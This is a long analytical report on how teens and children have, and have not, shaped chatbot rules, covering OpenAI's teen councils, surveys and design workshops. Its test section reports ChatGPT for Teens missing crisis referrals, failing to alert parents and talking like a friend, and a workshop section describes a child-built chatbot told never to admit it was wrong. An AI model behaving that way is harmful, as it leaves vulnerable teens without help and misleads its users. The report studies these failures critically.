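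Twelve days later, OpenAI announced another advisory body, a joint council with the education organisation CodeAI, and mentioned no seats for teens. According to *Partnering with CodeAI to prepare the first AI generation* (OpenAI, 2026), experts and leaders in child development, youth policy and learning science will give continuing guidance and help shape ChatGPT for Teens. High-school students can take part in the partnership by entering a competition to build things with AI. The panellists at OpenAI's public discussion about AI and teens on 5 October were also adult professionals. *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (Langreo, 2026) pictures and lists panellists from the APA, CodeAI, everyone.AI and the Center for Democracy & Technology, with an OpenAI executive as moderator.

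On 7 October 2026, OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* announced "a new teen AI council" and support for Boston Children's Hospital in engaging teens. The hospital's Digital Wellness Lab, whose research director sits on OpenAI's expert council, had 16 high-school students on its own advisory council in 2025–26, according to the lab's *2025-26 Student Advisory Council*. OpenAI's new teen council could influence later versions of the rules. But OpenAI announced it more than nine months after the Under-18 Principles and seven weeks after ChatGPT for Teens, so it is not evidence that teens helped to develop either.

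OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how it drafted the rules, who commented and what it changed. On the day ChatGPT for Teens launched, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law called for more transparency about how OpenAI built it (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). The group's executive director, Meetali Jain, argued that nobody could hold OpenAI to its word if the company policed itself.

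### Other companies and public input

In its July article, OpenAI compared keeping teens from AI until adulthood to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. Anthropic, by contrast, bars under-18s from its chatbot, Claude, so it has less need for separate rules for teens. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025. For a teen who used the service every day, this was a bigger change than anything in the Under-18 Principles. The company attributed the decision to news reports and to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, but did not mention feedback from teens.

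Companies that let teens use their AI have also tended to credit adults for the rules. When Google opened Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, to teens in 2023, it cited child-safety and child-development experts. In October 2025, Meta announced that its AI's answers to teens should follow the standard of a PG-13 film. This was part of new content settings for which Meta had asked thousands of parents to rate posts. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has ruled out erotic chatbots even for adults, so a separate rule for teens would not have to address them.

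AI companies have sometimes asked the general public how a model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, an exercise they called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles that participants favoured. Minors could not take part, although most 15-year-olds are well able to vote on short statements. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of its collective alignment project, in which it asked more than 1,000 people around the world about model behaviour, compared their views with the Model Spec and changed parts of the document. Participants could not comment on the Under-18 Principles, which did not yet exist. The project is still a useful precedent because OpenAI linked what people said to changes in its rules,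 which it could also do with teens.

### The October 2026 test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tests AI products that children use. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, two of its writers, Torney and Radesky, welcomed the idea of a distinct experience for minors but wanted evidence that it worked. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* notes that the institute had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" after testing the earlier parental controls. Torney and Radesky also asked how long alerts take to reach parents, how often the system fails to send one, and how many families had linked their accounts.

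The institute had already run a full set of tests in July and early August 2026. After the launch it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, having confirmed that these were in the new mode. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product and keep teens off ChatGPT until it could offer them a safe experience. Its main findings were:

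- Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.
- After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute considered warranted.
- On three of the five severe harms that the institute treats as red lines, ChatGPT fell below the required score of 95%.
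- ChatGPT still talked like a friend when testers treated it like a person.
- Teens could skip the tutoring in Study Mode with a "Show me the answer" option, and could leave Study Hours that a parent had set by deleting the prefix "@study".
- Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. Others got worse after the launch, according to the institute.

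The OpenAI Foundation supports the Youth AI Safety Institute, as OpenAI mentioned in June, and OpenAI had worked with Common Sense Media on a proposed law on children and AI. The institute discloses that it takes money from makers of products it evaluates, and states that it has complete editorial independence. The funding is less of a concern here because the verdict was not favourable.

OpenAI disputed the findings, arguing that most of the testing may have begun and ended "before activation of parental controls was complete", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story. This is a serious objection to the finding about alerts. The institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history, because only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered them. But a delay in activation might produce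 the same pattern if those accounts had also been linked for longer. Testers could distinguish the two explanations by linking a new account, using it harmlessly for several weeks, and then sending one explicit message. An alert would favour OpenAI's explanation. Even if OpenAI is right, parents who have just linked their accounts would need to know that the alerts are not working yet.

The objection is much weaker against the other findings. A crisis referral appears in the teen's own conversation and does not require a linked parent. Parental controls also do not explain why an account stays in adult mode after its user claims to be 13.

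### Bad rules and good rules that fail

Most of these failures involved rules that were reasonable as written. The Under-18 Principles already call for ChatGPT to direct a teen at imminent risk to emergency services or crisis resources, so a missed referral means that the model did not follow them reliably. OpenAI's policy is also to apply the teen experience when it is unsure of someone's age, so the accounts that stayed in adult mode point to a problem with age detection. ChatGPT could have failed in both ways even if a group of teens had approved all of the principles.

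Teens could have been more useful here as testers. They know how their friends write when they are struggling, which may not resemble the explicit language of a test prompt, and how classmates get around an age check. In a youth audit, young people test a system and report the harmful behaviour they find. An audit before launch could collect that knowledge, though engineers would still have to fix the problems it uncovered.

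The "Show me the answer" option is different because it was presumably a deliberate choice, and it would be a problem even if the software worked perfectly. Teens could have predicted how often their classmates would press it, but they also have an interest in keeping it, especially the night before a deadline. OpenAI would therefore have reason to trust their predictions about how people would use the option, and to be more careful with their opinion on whether it should exist.

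Whether teens' opinions about the alert rule could help fix the alerts depends on why the alerts failed. They would not help if the software simply missed explicit messages about suicide. But if OpenAI deliberately waits for a pattern to build up over several weeks, it has an unpublished rule about how much evidence justifies telling a parent. A high threshold spares teens some false alarms and protects their privacy, while a low one may bring help sooner. Teens have a direct stake in that choice, but they can't give a useful opinion on it unless OpenAI tells them where the threshold is.

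ChatGPT's friend-like replies may come from its rules as well as its training. Under the updated principles, the model should not encourage emotional dependence, but teens can choose a "friendly" style and turn up its warmth and enthusiasm. Torney and Radesky had pointed out in August that these commitments may conflict, because a warm voice can affect a teenager however the model describes itself. OpenAI could ask teens which settings make ChatGPT feel more like a friend than a tool. It would also need to compare how teens behave under different settings, since a teen who has grown attached to a chatbot may not realise it or want to admit it.

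## What children say in large surveys and consultations

Researchers have asked many thousands of children about AI, usually about how they use it and what worries them, and less often about rules. The main exception is 5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI*, published in July 2026. It reports the views of 1,128 children aged 10 to 17 in 49 countries, including what they think AI should never do. 5Rights Foundation coordinated the consultation with the UN human rights office, Save the Children, Plan International and several other organisations to inform the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

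### The Me & AI consultation

Thirteen children and young people from ten countries formed a reference group for the project. They already sat on the advisory boards of 5Rights Foundation or the Child and Youth Friendly Governance Project, so they probably had more practice at such work than most people their age. They suggested themes for the questionnaire. After the survey, they interpreted the results and developed the recommendations in two focus-group discussions. Staff of the supporting organisations helped to draft and edit the report, and the group reviewed it. Its quotations come from members of the group because the survey had only multiple-choice questions, a format the organisers chose to protect respondents' privacy and wellbeing.

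Fake information was the most common worry, at 68%. The loss of critical thinking skills came next (42%), followed by AI replacing jobs and AI using private information (35% each). Only 22% worried about being manipulated, although more than half wanted to forbid manipulation when the organisers asked what AI should never do. The answers to that question were:

- create fake images or videos of people (60%);
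- have a design that manipulates children or makes them addicted (53%);
- collect personal information (53%);
- show children things that make them feel unsafe, scared or uncomfortable (52%);
- pretend to be someone else (52%);
- target or manipulate children (52%);
- operate without children knowing about it (40%).

Half of the respondents held AI companies responsible for making AI safe and good for children. Parents and families followed with 41%, governments with 37%, international organisations such as the UN with 34%, schools with 29%, and children themselves with 22%. These figures add up to 213% because respondents chose about two of the six groups on average. The 22% therefore doesn't mean that children accepted a fifth of the responsibility.

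### Recommendations that could become rules

Three of the report's eight recommendations are to support parents, provide lessons about AI, and improve the teaching of critical thinking. These could do a lot of good, but a company can't write them into a chatbot's instructions. The recommendation for clear laws and accountability mentions some concerns, such as impersonation and privacy violations, but doesn't specify what the law should prohibit. Another recommendation, "Design AI to strengthen human capabilities and wellbeing", is too general to determine how a chatbot should respond.

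Other requests, and some of the things that children would forbid, are closer to behaviour rules:

| What children asked for | A rule it could become | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| No fake images or videos of people | Refuse to make realistic images of real people | Whether a child may edit a photo of themselves, or a friend who agrees |
| Clear labels on AI-generated content | Mark every image and video the system makes | Whether an essay needs a label too |
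| Encouragement to seek support from trusted people | Suggest a trusted adult when a user is struggling | What to suggest if that adult is the problem |
| Safeguards that encourage independent thinking | Give hints before a full answer to homework | Whether the student can insist on the answer |
| Fewer features that encourage excessive use | Never urge a user to stay when they want to leave | How much use is excessive |
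| Simple ways to report concerns and reach a human | Offer a report button and a route to a person | Who answers, and how quickly |

OpenAI already has versions of the rules on trusted adults and homework hints. Most of the remaining disagreement is about details like those in the last column, which the survey does little to settle.

One recommendation also goes further than the survey results by including doctors and therapists among the people AI should never replace. Only 41% of respondents chose them, compared with 69% for family time and 66% for teachers. One in ten had used AI to find help when they felt unsafe, scared or uncomfortable. A company that cited *Me & AI* as its reason for stopping a chatbot from discussing mental health would be following the reference group and the report's editors, not most of the children who answered.

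### How far the percentages reach

A margin of error measures how far a survey result may be from the truth because of the luck of the draw. For a random sample of 1,128 and an answer near 50%, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,128) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 percentage points. If the organisers had drawn their respondents at random from the world's children, the 53% who would forbid manipulative or addictive design would suggest a true figure between about 50% and 56%.

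The formula does not work for volunteers. 5Rights Foundation does not explain how the organisers found their respondents, but most were probably volunteers, and children who volunteer for a survey about AI and their rights may well be more worried than their classmates. If half of all children worry about fake information, and the worried ones are twice as likely to fill in the questionnaire, two-thirds of the respondents will be worried. A bigger sample would only produce the same wrong answer more precisely. The number of countries doesn't solve the problem either, since 1,128 respondents in 49 countries is an average of 23 per country.

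UNICEF Innocenti's ten-country survey, which used nationally representative samples, found a much lower figure: on average, 32% of children worried about people using AI to spread false information. Volunteering alone probably can't explain the difference, because worried children would have to be about four and a half times as likely to respond as the others to turn 32% into 68%. The questions also differed, since "fake information" is a broader worry than people spreading falsehoods with AI. Most of the children in the UNICEF surveys had never used AI, and 23% did not know whether they had any of the listed worries or preferred not to say. False information still ranked near the top in both studies, and that ranking is more reliable than either percentage.

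A much larger survey has the same weakness. Generation Unlimited's *Time to Act* includes answers from 53,878 young people in 184 countries, collected through U-Report, UNICEF's platform for polling young people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than half a percentage point. But UNICEF (2025) warns that its U-Report polls in the Philippines show only "a general sentiment" and are not statistically significant.

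Generation Unlimited ran the survey of 54,000 people for a report about jobs and AI skills. UNICEF later used the survey and focus groups in India as the basis for a statement on AI by children and young people, according to its *Responsible AI for Children and Young People*. UNICEF's *Need for safe, inclusive and empowering AI framework for children* reports that a youth advocate for UNICEF India read the statement out at the India AI Impact Summit. The summary in Generation Unlimited's *Statement from Children and Young People* mentions misinformation, dependence on chatbots and unequal access, and calls for AI that is safe, inclusive and transparent. Almost nobody would disagree with that summary, and a company could not derive a particular rule from it. The survey respondents answered before the statement was written, so they did not endorse its wording. Some may have been adults, because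 UNICEF describes them as "children and young people".

Companies also commission surveys. TikTok (2024) published research that the polling firm YouGov carried out with ConnectSafely among more than 12,000 teens and parents. According to TikTok, the research showed a desire for more opportunities to work alongside platforms. TikTok had an interest in this finding, which it reported in the same announcement that launched its youth council. Teens may want such opportunities, but the finding doesn't show which rules they would change. The research was mainly about how families discuss online safety. In the United States, 43% of teens said they avoid some of these conversations. AI-generated or manipulated content was the easiest topic, with 82% of teens and 80% of parents comfortable discussing it together.

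### Where teens and parents differ

Surveys that put the same question to both generations are more useful for rule-makers, because they show where asking only parents would give the wrong answer. Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues (2026), in *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU*, compared 539 teens aged 12 to 17 with 557 parents in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. Majorities of both groups supported all five of the policies in the table below. Lisbon Council's *Support for AI Policies* (2026) separates strong support from moderate support:

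| Policy | Parents in favour | Teens in favour | Parents strongly in favour | Teens strongly in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must verify users' ages | 86% | 68% | 63% | 33% |
| A government body oversees AI | 81% | 65% | 52% | 29% |
| Companies must test the safety of tools that minors use | 87% | 73% | 63% | 41% |
| Companies must label AI content | 88% | 81% | 65% | 47% |
| Companies are accountable for harm | 85% | 78% | 66% | 53% |

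The margin of error is about 4 points for each group and about 6 points for the difference between them. The 7-point gaps on labelling and accountability barely exceed that. The gap on age checks is much clearer, at 18 points overall and 30 points for strong support. Teens have the most to lose from age checks, which could keep them out of products they use now. Two-thirds still favoured them, which counts against the assumption that minors will always ask for fewer restrictions. Support might drop if the question mentioned a face scan or an identity document.

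Parents and teens disagreed more sharply about school. Given two statements to choose from, 49% of teens said using AI in assignments is innovative and schools should encourage it, while 49% of parents said it is unethical and deserves consequences. Common Sense Media (2026) found a similar split in the United States, though three in four parents and three in four children aged 12 to 17 supported government oversight of AI. If a company asked only parents about homework help, many teens would probably try to get around the resulting rule, and if it asked only teens, their parents might reject it. But 78% of the European teens said young people need to learn to think critically without AI, so many of them might accept a chatbot that gives hints before answers.

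Parents also misjudge what teens do with AI. In the same European survey, 20% of parents thought that teens use it for companionship, but only 5% of teens reported doing so. For personal advice, the figures were 33% of parents and 18% of teens. Parents underestimated searches for information, which 56% of teens reported and 39% of parents expected. Some teens may have been reluctant to admit to using AI for companionship, especially as YouGov reached them through their parents, but that can't explain why parents underestimated searches for information.

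UK Safer Internet Centre's *Smart tech, safe choices* (2026) reports surveys of 2,018 children aged 8 to 17 and 2,000 parents in Britain, weighted to be nationally representative. Of the children, 54% used AI to help with homework or studying, but only 31% of parents thought their child did. The two groups were much closer in how many worried about someone using AI to make inappropriate pictures of the child (60% of children and 65% of parents). Parents can therefore represent their children's interests fairly well on fake images, but less reliably on everyday use, which many of them haven't noticed.

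The gap between the generations varies by country and question. Across six possible harms from AI, Dutch parents were on average 29 points more concerned than Dutch teens, while in Poland the gap was only 11 points. The policy results come from four countries and can't represent the whole European Union, although the Lisbon Council presents them that way. In the ten countries UNICEF Innocenti studied, parents were only 3 to 6 points more likely than children to choose each of the five worries listed.

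Some comparisons between teens and parents are weaker than they look because the teens report what they have done, while the parents report what they would allow. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of American teens had got emotional support from chatbots. About eight in ten parents accepted teens using chatbots to search for information, but parents were much less comfortable with emotional support (Pew Research Center, 2026). A teen who has asked a chatbot for support may still agree with those parents that it was a bad idea.

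### What a list of answers leaves out

Fixed answers let researchers count opinions, but someone has to choose the options first. In *Me & AI*, 8% of respondents ticked "other" when asked about their worries, and the multiple-choice form gave them no room to explain. The option about design that "manipulates children or makes them addicted" combines two complaints, so nobody can tell how many children objected to only one. The published totals also group 10-year-olds with 17-year-olds, who might want very different rules.

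The number of answers respondents may give also affects the results. In *Generative AI in Uncertain Times*, Powers-O'Brien and Rochman (2025) asked 1,000 Americans aged 15 to 18 who used generative AI for their single biggest concern. The loss of critical thinking skills came first, with 19%. In *Me & AI*, where children could choose several worries, 42% chose the same concern. A campaigner could quote either figure accurately, but the two give very different impressions of how much young people care.

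In the same American survey, 54% of respondents said young people should be involved in designing generative AI tools, and 17% said they should not. This is the most direct evidence that young users want a part in the work, although the sample included 18-year-olds and TikTok helped to fund the research. In the focus groups, some participants wanted to make the tools safer and more inclusive, others were interested in the engineering, and one 15-year-old girl preferred finding and fixing faults to designing the tools. A bug-reporting scheme could therefore satisfy some of the 54%, but others would be satisfied only by a say over the rules.

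Powers-O'Brien and Rochman found a similar problem with the word "safe". In their survey, 60% of respondents felt safe when using generative AI and 29% felt neither safe nor unsafe. When they discussed the results with teens, an 18-year-old girl said she would choose the middle answer partly because of AI's effect on the environment. A company that read the 29% as mild doubt about its content filters would misunderstand answers like hers.

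Talking to teens first can improve a survey's answer options. Focus group participants often said that they did not discuss their feelings with AI but knew people who did, so the researchers added an answer for respondents who only knew someone who had. In the survey, 20% chose that answer, and another 42% said they had discussed their feelings with a chatbot themselves. LGBTQ+ teens, who were more likely to have done so (53%, against 35% of the others), made up 34% of the sample, and the researchers did not adjust for this. If LGBTQ+ teens had made up 15%, the 42% would have been about 38%, still far above Pew's 12%, even though Pew's figure covers all teens and not only AI users. "Talked about your feelings" probably includes many conversations that a teen would not describe as emotional support.

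Other researchers have used interviews before or alongside a survey. The polling firm SSRS tested the questionnaire for *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) in interviews with young people before surveying Americans aged 9 to 17. Staksrud, Mascheroni and colleagues (2026), in *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI*, combined a survey of 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 with interviews with 244 teens. Open discussion can also show whether children care enough about a subject to raise it unprompted. Özkul and Vosloo (2025), in *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI*, describe consultations in seven countries about children's interests online. AI was not a specific focus, but children brought it up in all seven.

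A company that wanted to know what teens think of parental alerts could first interview teens to learn their reasons for objecting, including some that adults had not thought of, and then survey a random sample to measure how common each reason is at 13 and at 17. The survey could also ask whether teens would hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot that might tell a parent, though their answers would only be predictions.

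## Design workshops in which children decide how an AI should behave

In a design workshop, children draw screens, act out conversations or write a chatbot's instructions, and researchers use the results to work out how the system should behave. A workshop gives teens more room to write a better rule than a survey does, though a survey can measure how many of them dislike the existing one. The approach dates back at least to the early 1980s, when the UTOPIA project brought Swedish newspaper workers into the design of new graphics workstations, according to UXPA's *Kidsteam*, which explains how researchers at the University of Maryland design with children. *Children as Design Partners*, from the University of Maryland Human Computer Interaction Lab, describes the design team those researchers formed in 1998, which included seven children aged 7 to 11 who met researchers in computer science,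 education, art and robotics twice a week.

### What children do in a design team

Allison Druin, one of the Maryland researchers, distinguished four roles that children can have in the design of technology. Fails, Guha and Druin (2013), in *Methods and Techniques for Involving Children in the Design of New Technology*, use the same roles to survey the field. For a chatbot that can alert parents, they would work like this:

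1. User: adults watch a teen use the finished chatbot and notice, for example, that the teen skips the notice about alerts.
2. Tester: a teen tries an unfinished version, and adults fix what was confusing before release.
3. Informant: adults ask teens for ideas at points that the adults choose, perhaps through sketches at the start and interviews near the end.
4. Design partner: teens work with adults from beginning to end and help to decide which problem the team should solve.

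A tester can point out that a chatbot's alert is badly worded, while a design partner can ask why the chatbot should send one at all. Researchers often call teens "co-designers" when they were testers or informants, so it is worth checking what the teens did.

The fourth role is central to cooperative inquiry, the Maryland team's method, which treats adults and children as equals. A typical session has four steps:

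1. An adult gives the group a prompt, such as "What should a chatbot do when somebody your age tells it a secret?"
2. Children and adults sketch or build an answer together in small groups, using paper, craft materials or sticky notes.
3. Each group presents its prototype, and an adult writes the recurring ideas on a board.
4. After the children have gone home, the adults go through the prototypes and notes and decide what to build or ask next.

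Young children find it hard to put abstract ideas into words, and a drawing gives adults something concrete to ask about, though nobody expects to build exactly what the child drew. The children have usually left by the time adults decide what the drawing meant, so the promise of equality is weakest at this stage. The prompt also affects the result, because a group that has to design the wording of an alert will produce wording even if half its members think there should be no alert.

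### From a complaint to a rule

*Operationalizing Governance for Youth-Facing LLM Well-being Support* (Guan, Goeschl and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail for readers to trace how a teenager's remark became a rule. The researchers studied chatbots that support young people's wellbeing before any clinical problem develops. In workshops in the Netherlands, 24 young people with an average age of 17.6 revised a set of invented users until they seemed realistic. One of the seven final characters was Ashley, a 13-year-old with obsessive compulsive disorder who is finding her way through secondary school. The researchers then interviewed five other teens aged 14 to 16, four parents and five youth care workers about how a chatbot should treat these characters. They sorted the answers into 11 themes and, for each theme, wrote a rule and a message from Ashley that could test it.

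| What a teen said | Rule the researchers wrote | Test message |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot should ask "what else" straight after a first answer | Find out what the user wants help with before giving guidance | Everything feels harder since Ashley started secondary school |
| What a user types could end up with their parents | Treat privacy worries as legitimate, and do not press for details | Ashley does not want her family to find out and wants to change the subject |
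| In serious cases, a "social map" should help refer the user to an organisation | Connect the user to people when conversation is not enough | Ashley wishes her friends were more into drawing, cooking or fashion |

The first rule stays close to what the teen said. The second shifts the subject slightly, from the teen's worry about where the information goes to how the chatbot should respond to that worry. A chatbot could follow this rule while the company alerted Ashley's mother. A rule closer to the complaint would require the chatbot to explain, before the user confides in it, who might learn of the conversation. In the third row, the teen talked about serious situations, but the test message is about hobbies, so a chatbot could pass without being able to recognise a serious situation.

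These are still sensible rules, and Guan and colleagues call them preliminary. But the researchers chose the wording and the tests. Showing the five teens the finished rules and asking "Is this what you meant?" would be an easy way to catch such shifts.

Complaints about refusals are even more open to interpretation. Adolescents interviewed for *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* complained about generic answers and rigid safety filters. A designer could respond to the complaint about filters by making them less sensitive, by having the chatbot give a crisis line's number and then keep talking, or by keeping the filters and having the chatbot explain why it stopped. These options carry very different risks, and a clinician might well choose differently from a teen.

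Repeating the exercise lets participants correct misunderstandings. *Enhancing Mental Wellness in Kenyan Adolescents and Young People* describes a project in which young people sketched features for a chatbot and suggested language and content. The researchers summarised the suggestions, reviewed them with clinical and technical colleagues and changed the chatbot before the next of three planned rounds. Adults still decided what to change, but participants in the second round could see what had happened to the ideas from the first.

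### What happened when children wrote the instructions

Children can also write a chatbot's rules themselves, which removes one layer of interpretation. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, report on American workshops in which 115 learners aged 8 to 18 made 119 chatbots. The learners wrote each chatbot's purpose, personality, tone and rules. They also set four sliders to low, medium or high:

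- Confidence controlled how definite the chatbot sounded. At the low setting it would begin with words like "I'm not sure, but", and at the high setting it simply stated the answer.
- Transparency controlled how openly it explained its reasoning and its limits.
- Formality ranged from casual to precise language.
- Assertiveness controlled whether it gave way when a user disagreed.

If low counts as 1 and high as 3, the average final settings were:

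| School level | Chatbots | Confidence | Transparency | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary (about 7 to 9) | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Middle (10 to 13) | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| High (14 to 18) | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 | 2.29 |

Both younger groups chose significantly more confidence than the high-school students, and significantly less transparency. Assertiveness did not differ significantly between the groups.

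The paper counts 76 elementary pupils among its 115 participants, but its figures of 45 second-graders and 33 third-graders add up to 78. It also gives the youngest pupils' ages as 8 to 9 in one place and 7 to 9 in another. These discrepancies hardly affect the results. A bigger problem is that the age comparison counts each chatbot separately. The 24 middle-school pupils made 58 chatbots, so one pupil's preference for confidence could count two or three times. The groups also took different courses: the youngest attended a three-week summer programme, the middle-school pupils a two-day camp, and the 15 high-school students a weekly online class. Ozturk and colleagues therefore treat the age differences as exploratory.

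Of the 34 chatbots that middle-school pupils made about hobbies, five gave wrong answers on purpose and five gave nonsense or went off topic. One had instructions never to admit that it was wrong. A pupil who had built one chatbot for science and another for false answers called both "pretty trustworthy", because "they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". This makes sense if "trustworthy" means reliable, but the second chatbot would mislead a classmate who didn't know its purpose.

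High-school students tied trust to a chatbot's openness about its limits more often than younger pupils did. One found that a very confident and assertive chatbot tended to stick to its mistakes, whereas medium settings let a user correct it. At least one younger pupil had also worked this out, turning confidence "way up" on a chatbot designed to be wrong but setting it to medium on a school-related one so that it would accept corrections. A 12-year-old may therefore be able to reason about when a chatbot should sound sure, despite the average difference between age groups.

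The joke chatbots do not account for the whole difference in confidence. Among chatbots for schoolwork, the average was 2.69 in middle school and 2.13 in high school, although there were few high-school chatbots to compare. A company that let 11-year-olds set the tone of a homework helper might end up with one that sounded sure of everything. If children of this age take a confident tone as a sign of reliability, they are more likely to believe a confident mistake, so a chatbot for them should probably express doubt more readily. The setting they choose is still useful evidence of how they would respond to a chatbot.

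Pupils revised a chatbot's written rules more than any other part they could edit, and these revisions made up 31% of all edits. Ozturk and colleagues take this to mean that pupils saw rules as the main way to make a chatbot reliable. A feature of the software complicates this interpretation. To teach pupils about AI errors, the software sometimes replaced a chatbot's answer with a fluent but false one. A separate AI model graded the pupil's instructions for clarity, specificity and coherence, and the false answers stopped once none of the grades was low. Pupils could not turn this feature off or see any mention of it on the screen.

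After a series of false answers, one middle-school pupil added a rule to "always double-check information" and reported that it helped a lot. The rule itself may have worked, but making the instructions more specific could also have earned them a better grade, after which the software would have stopped inserting errors. The tool rewarded pupils for writing clearer rules in a way that an ordinary chatbot might not. Even in this tool, when an AI model scored replies from 61 chatbots made by the two older groups, only 62% of the replies followed the pupils' rules well enough to pass.

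A workshop that seeks rules from several age groups could vary the task by age. Younger children could write instructions for a chatbot that a classmate will use for homework without knowing who built it, and then watch the classmate use it. This setup would make it harder to treat a wrong answer as a success. Older teens could write the sentence in which a chatbot admits what it doesn't know. Before anyone sets a slider, the adults should ask each child what "trustworthy" means, because a 10-year-old may mean obedient or kind, while a 16-year-old may mean honest about its limits. All ages would also need a blank field, because the four sliders steer children towards questions of style. Ozturk and colleagues point out that a child who thought trust was about privacy had nowhere to enter it.

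### Advice, emergencies and parents

The people Guan and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed on how a chatbot should talk, but not on when it should refer a user to someone else. Parents and care workers wanted firm limits. One care worker found it frightening that an AI would even answer a question about a third world war. Teens suggested an intermediate step, where the chatbot finds a true story from a young person who has had the same problem. The researchers turned this into a rule that a chatbot may offer such stories from forums, interviews or social media, as long as it does not present them as expert advice. They found no similar rule in the guidance from UNICEF, the World Health Organization, the American Psychological Association or 5Rights Foundation.

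The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. One teen's example was a person with few friends who had learned to make some, and a story like that could do a lot of good and seems unlikely to do harm. The adults were thinking more about clinical judgements and dangerous subjects. A forum story could endanger a teen who is thinking about suicide, since it might describe a method. A sensible rule could allow peer stories about loneliness and forbid them about self-harm, but the researchers left open which situations would qualify and which sources a chatbot could search. The parents were also an unusual sample. They were 50 to 69 years old and their children were 25 on average, so some of them were remembering their children's teenage years.

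Teens had a more direct effect on Roo, a sexual-health chatbot that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive-health organisation, offers to the public. *Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot* (2026) reports how 15 LGBTQ+ teens aged 15 to 18, three of them already 18, tried it and discussed it for a week on a private server. Researchers at Northwestern University posted three open questions, and the teens replied in writing and marked the comments they agreed with. They wanted:

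- answers to questions of medium depth, which Roo often could not handle;
- more information for transgender users;
- information about sexual assault and miscarriage;
- a clear statement of whether they were talking to an AI;
- a way to reach a human.

Planned Parenthood then changed the public product as well as the study version. It added 15 answers on transgender health and new entries on the missing subjects, and it rewrote Roo's introduction to make clear that Roo is an AI with limits. The paper prints the complaints next to the changes, so readers can trace one to the other. The changes were relatively easy to make because Roo chooses from answers prewritten by staff. Users see a new answer exactly as it was written, whereas a new instruction to a model like ChatGPT may not have the intended effect.

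Some of the changes depended on how Planned Parenthood interpreted participants' comments. One participant thought that Roo should understand questions phrased in gendered terms, because many girls would ask them that way. Planned Parenthood responded by making its suggested questions gender-neutral. Both may be good ideas, but the participant was talking about the questions Roo can understand, and the organisation changed the ones it displays. *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot* describes an earlier project that treated what a chatbot understands separately from what it says. The researchers, who held focus groups with students and pastoral staff at a school, trained their chatbot to understand slang but answer in plain English.

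Other requests conflicted. One teen wanted statistics because they found "it depends" a useless answer, and seven others approved of the comment. Another warned that mentioning a typical age for first sex could put pressure on readers. Planned Parenthood added statistics with more context, a reasonable compromise that neither teen had proposed.

The teens also deserve less credit for one change than it may seem. In several comments, they asked for access to a human educator, which the public version of Roo already offered. The researchers had removed this feature from the test version because it could have interfered with a clinical trial. Planned Parenthood later added more phrases that lead users to the existing service. By Druin's definitions, the 15 teens were testers and informants, since Roo existed before they saw it and staff decided which requests were feasible. They still had more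 influence than many children who help with a design from the beginning but have no organisation to build it.

Young people can also influence a chatbot before it is built. *Recentring young people in AI for mental health support* describes an earlier mental-health chatbot by the researcher Christine Grové, who worked with a group aged 15 to 17 from the earliest phase. The group made the chatbot gender-neutral and added drugs, alcohol and sexuality to its subjects. A cautious adult might have left out all three, but they may be the subjects a teen is most reluctant to raise with a parent.

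Neurodivergent teens, such as those with autism or ADHD, may need different rules. *An Evidence-Based AI Virtual Assistant for Young People* (Bryant, Hallett and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for young people with ADHD that was developed through co-design. The most specific proposals for crisis responses come from *As AI Companions Reshape Teen Life, Neurodivergent Youth Deserve a Voice* (Weinberger, 2025), an opinion article by an autistic researcher. Weinberger warns that an automatic red flag can feel like punishment, and that a user in distress may think they have broken the company's rules. Weinberger would have the chatbot slow down, use simpler language and show sources of help immediately. If it hands the user over to a crisis line, it should pass on what the user agrees to share, and only that, so that they don't have to explain everything again.

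Weinberger also points out that an alert to parents could reveal a teen's sexual orientation or gender identity. OpenAI's alerts do not include the conversation, but a worried parent will probably ask what it was about. These are one adult's arguments, not workshop findings, so they do not show how many autistic teens would agree. But they give a workshop something better to discuss than a general question about safety. Teens could compare two versions of the same crisis message and mark the words that would make them close the app.

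### Consent, assent and safety

Researchers who work with minors normally need a parent's consent and the child's own assent. Ozturk and colleagues obtained both, with the parents' consent in writing. Assent should mean that a child understands the task and can refuse or stop without losing anything. This is hard to guarantee in a classroom. In that study, all the pupils did the same activities whether or not they had consent to take part in the research. It is harder still when a study depends on concealing something from the children. The hidden false answers probably did little harm in a lesson about AI errors, but the same trick would be indefensible in a workshop on chatbots that give advice about self-harm.

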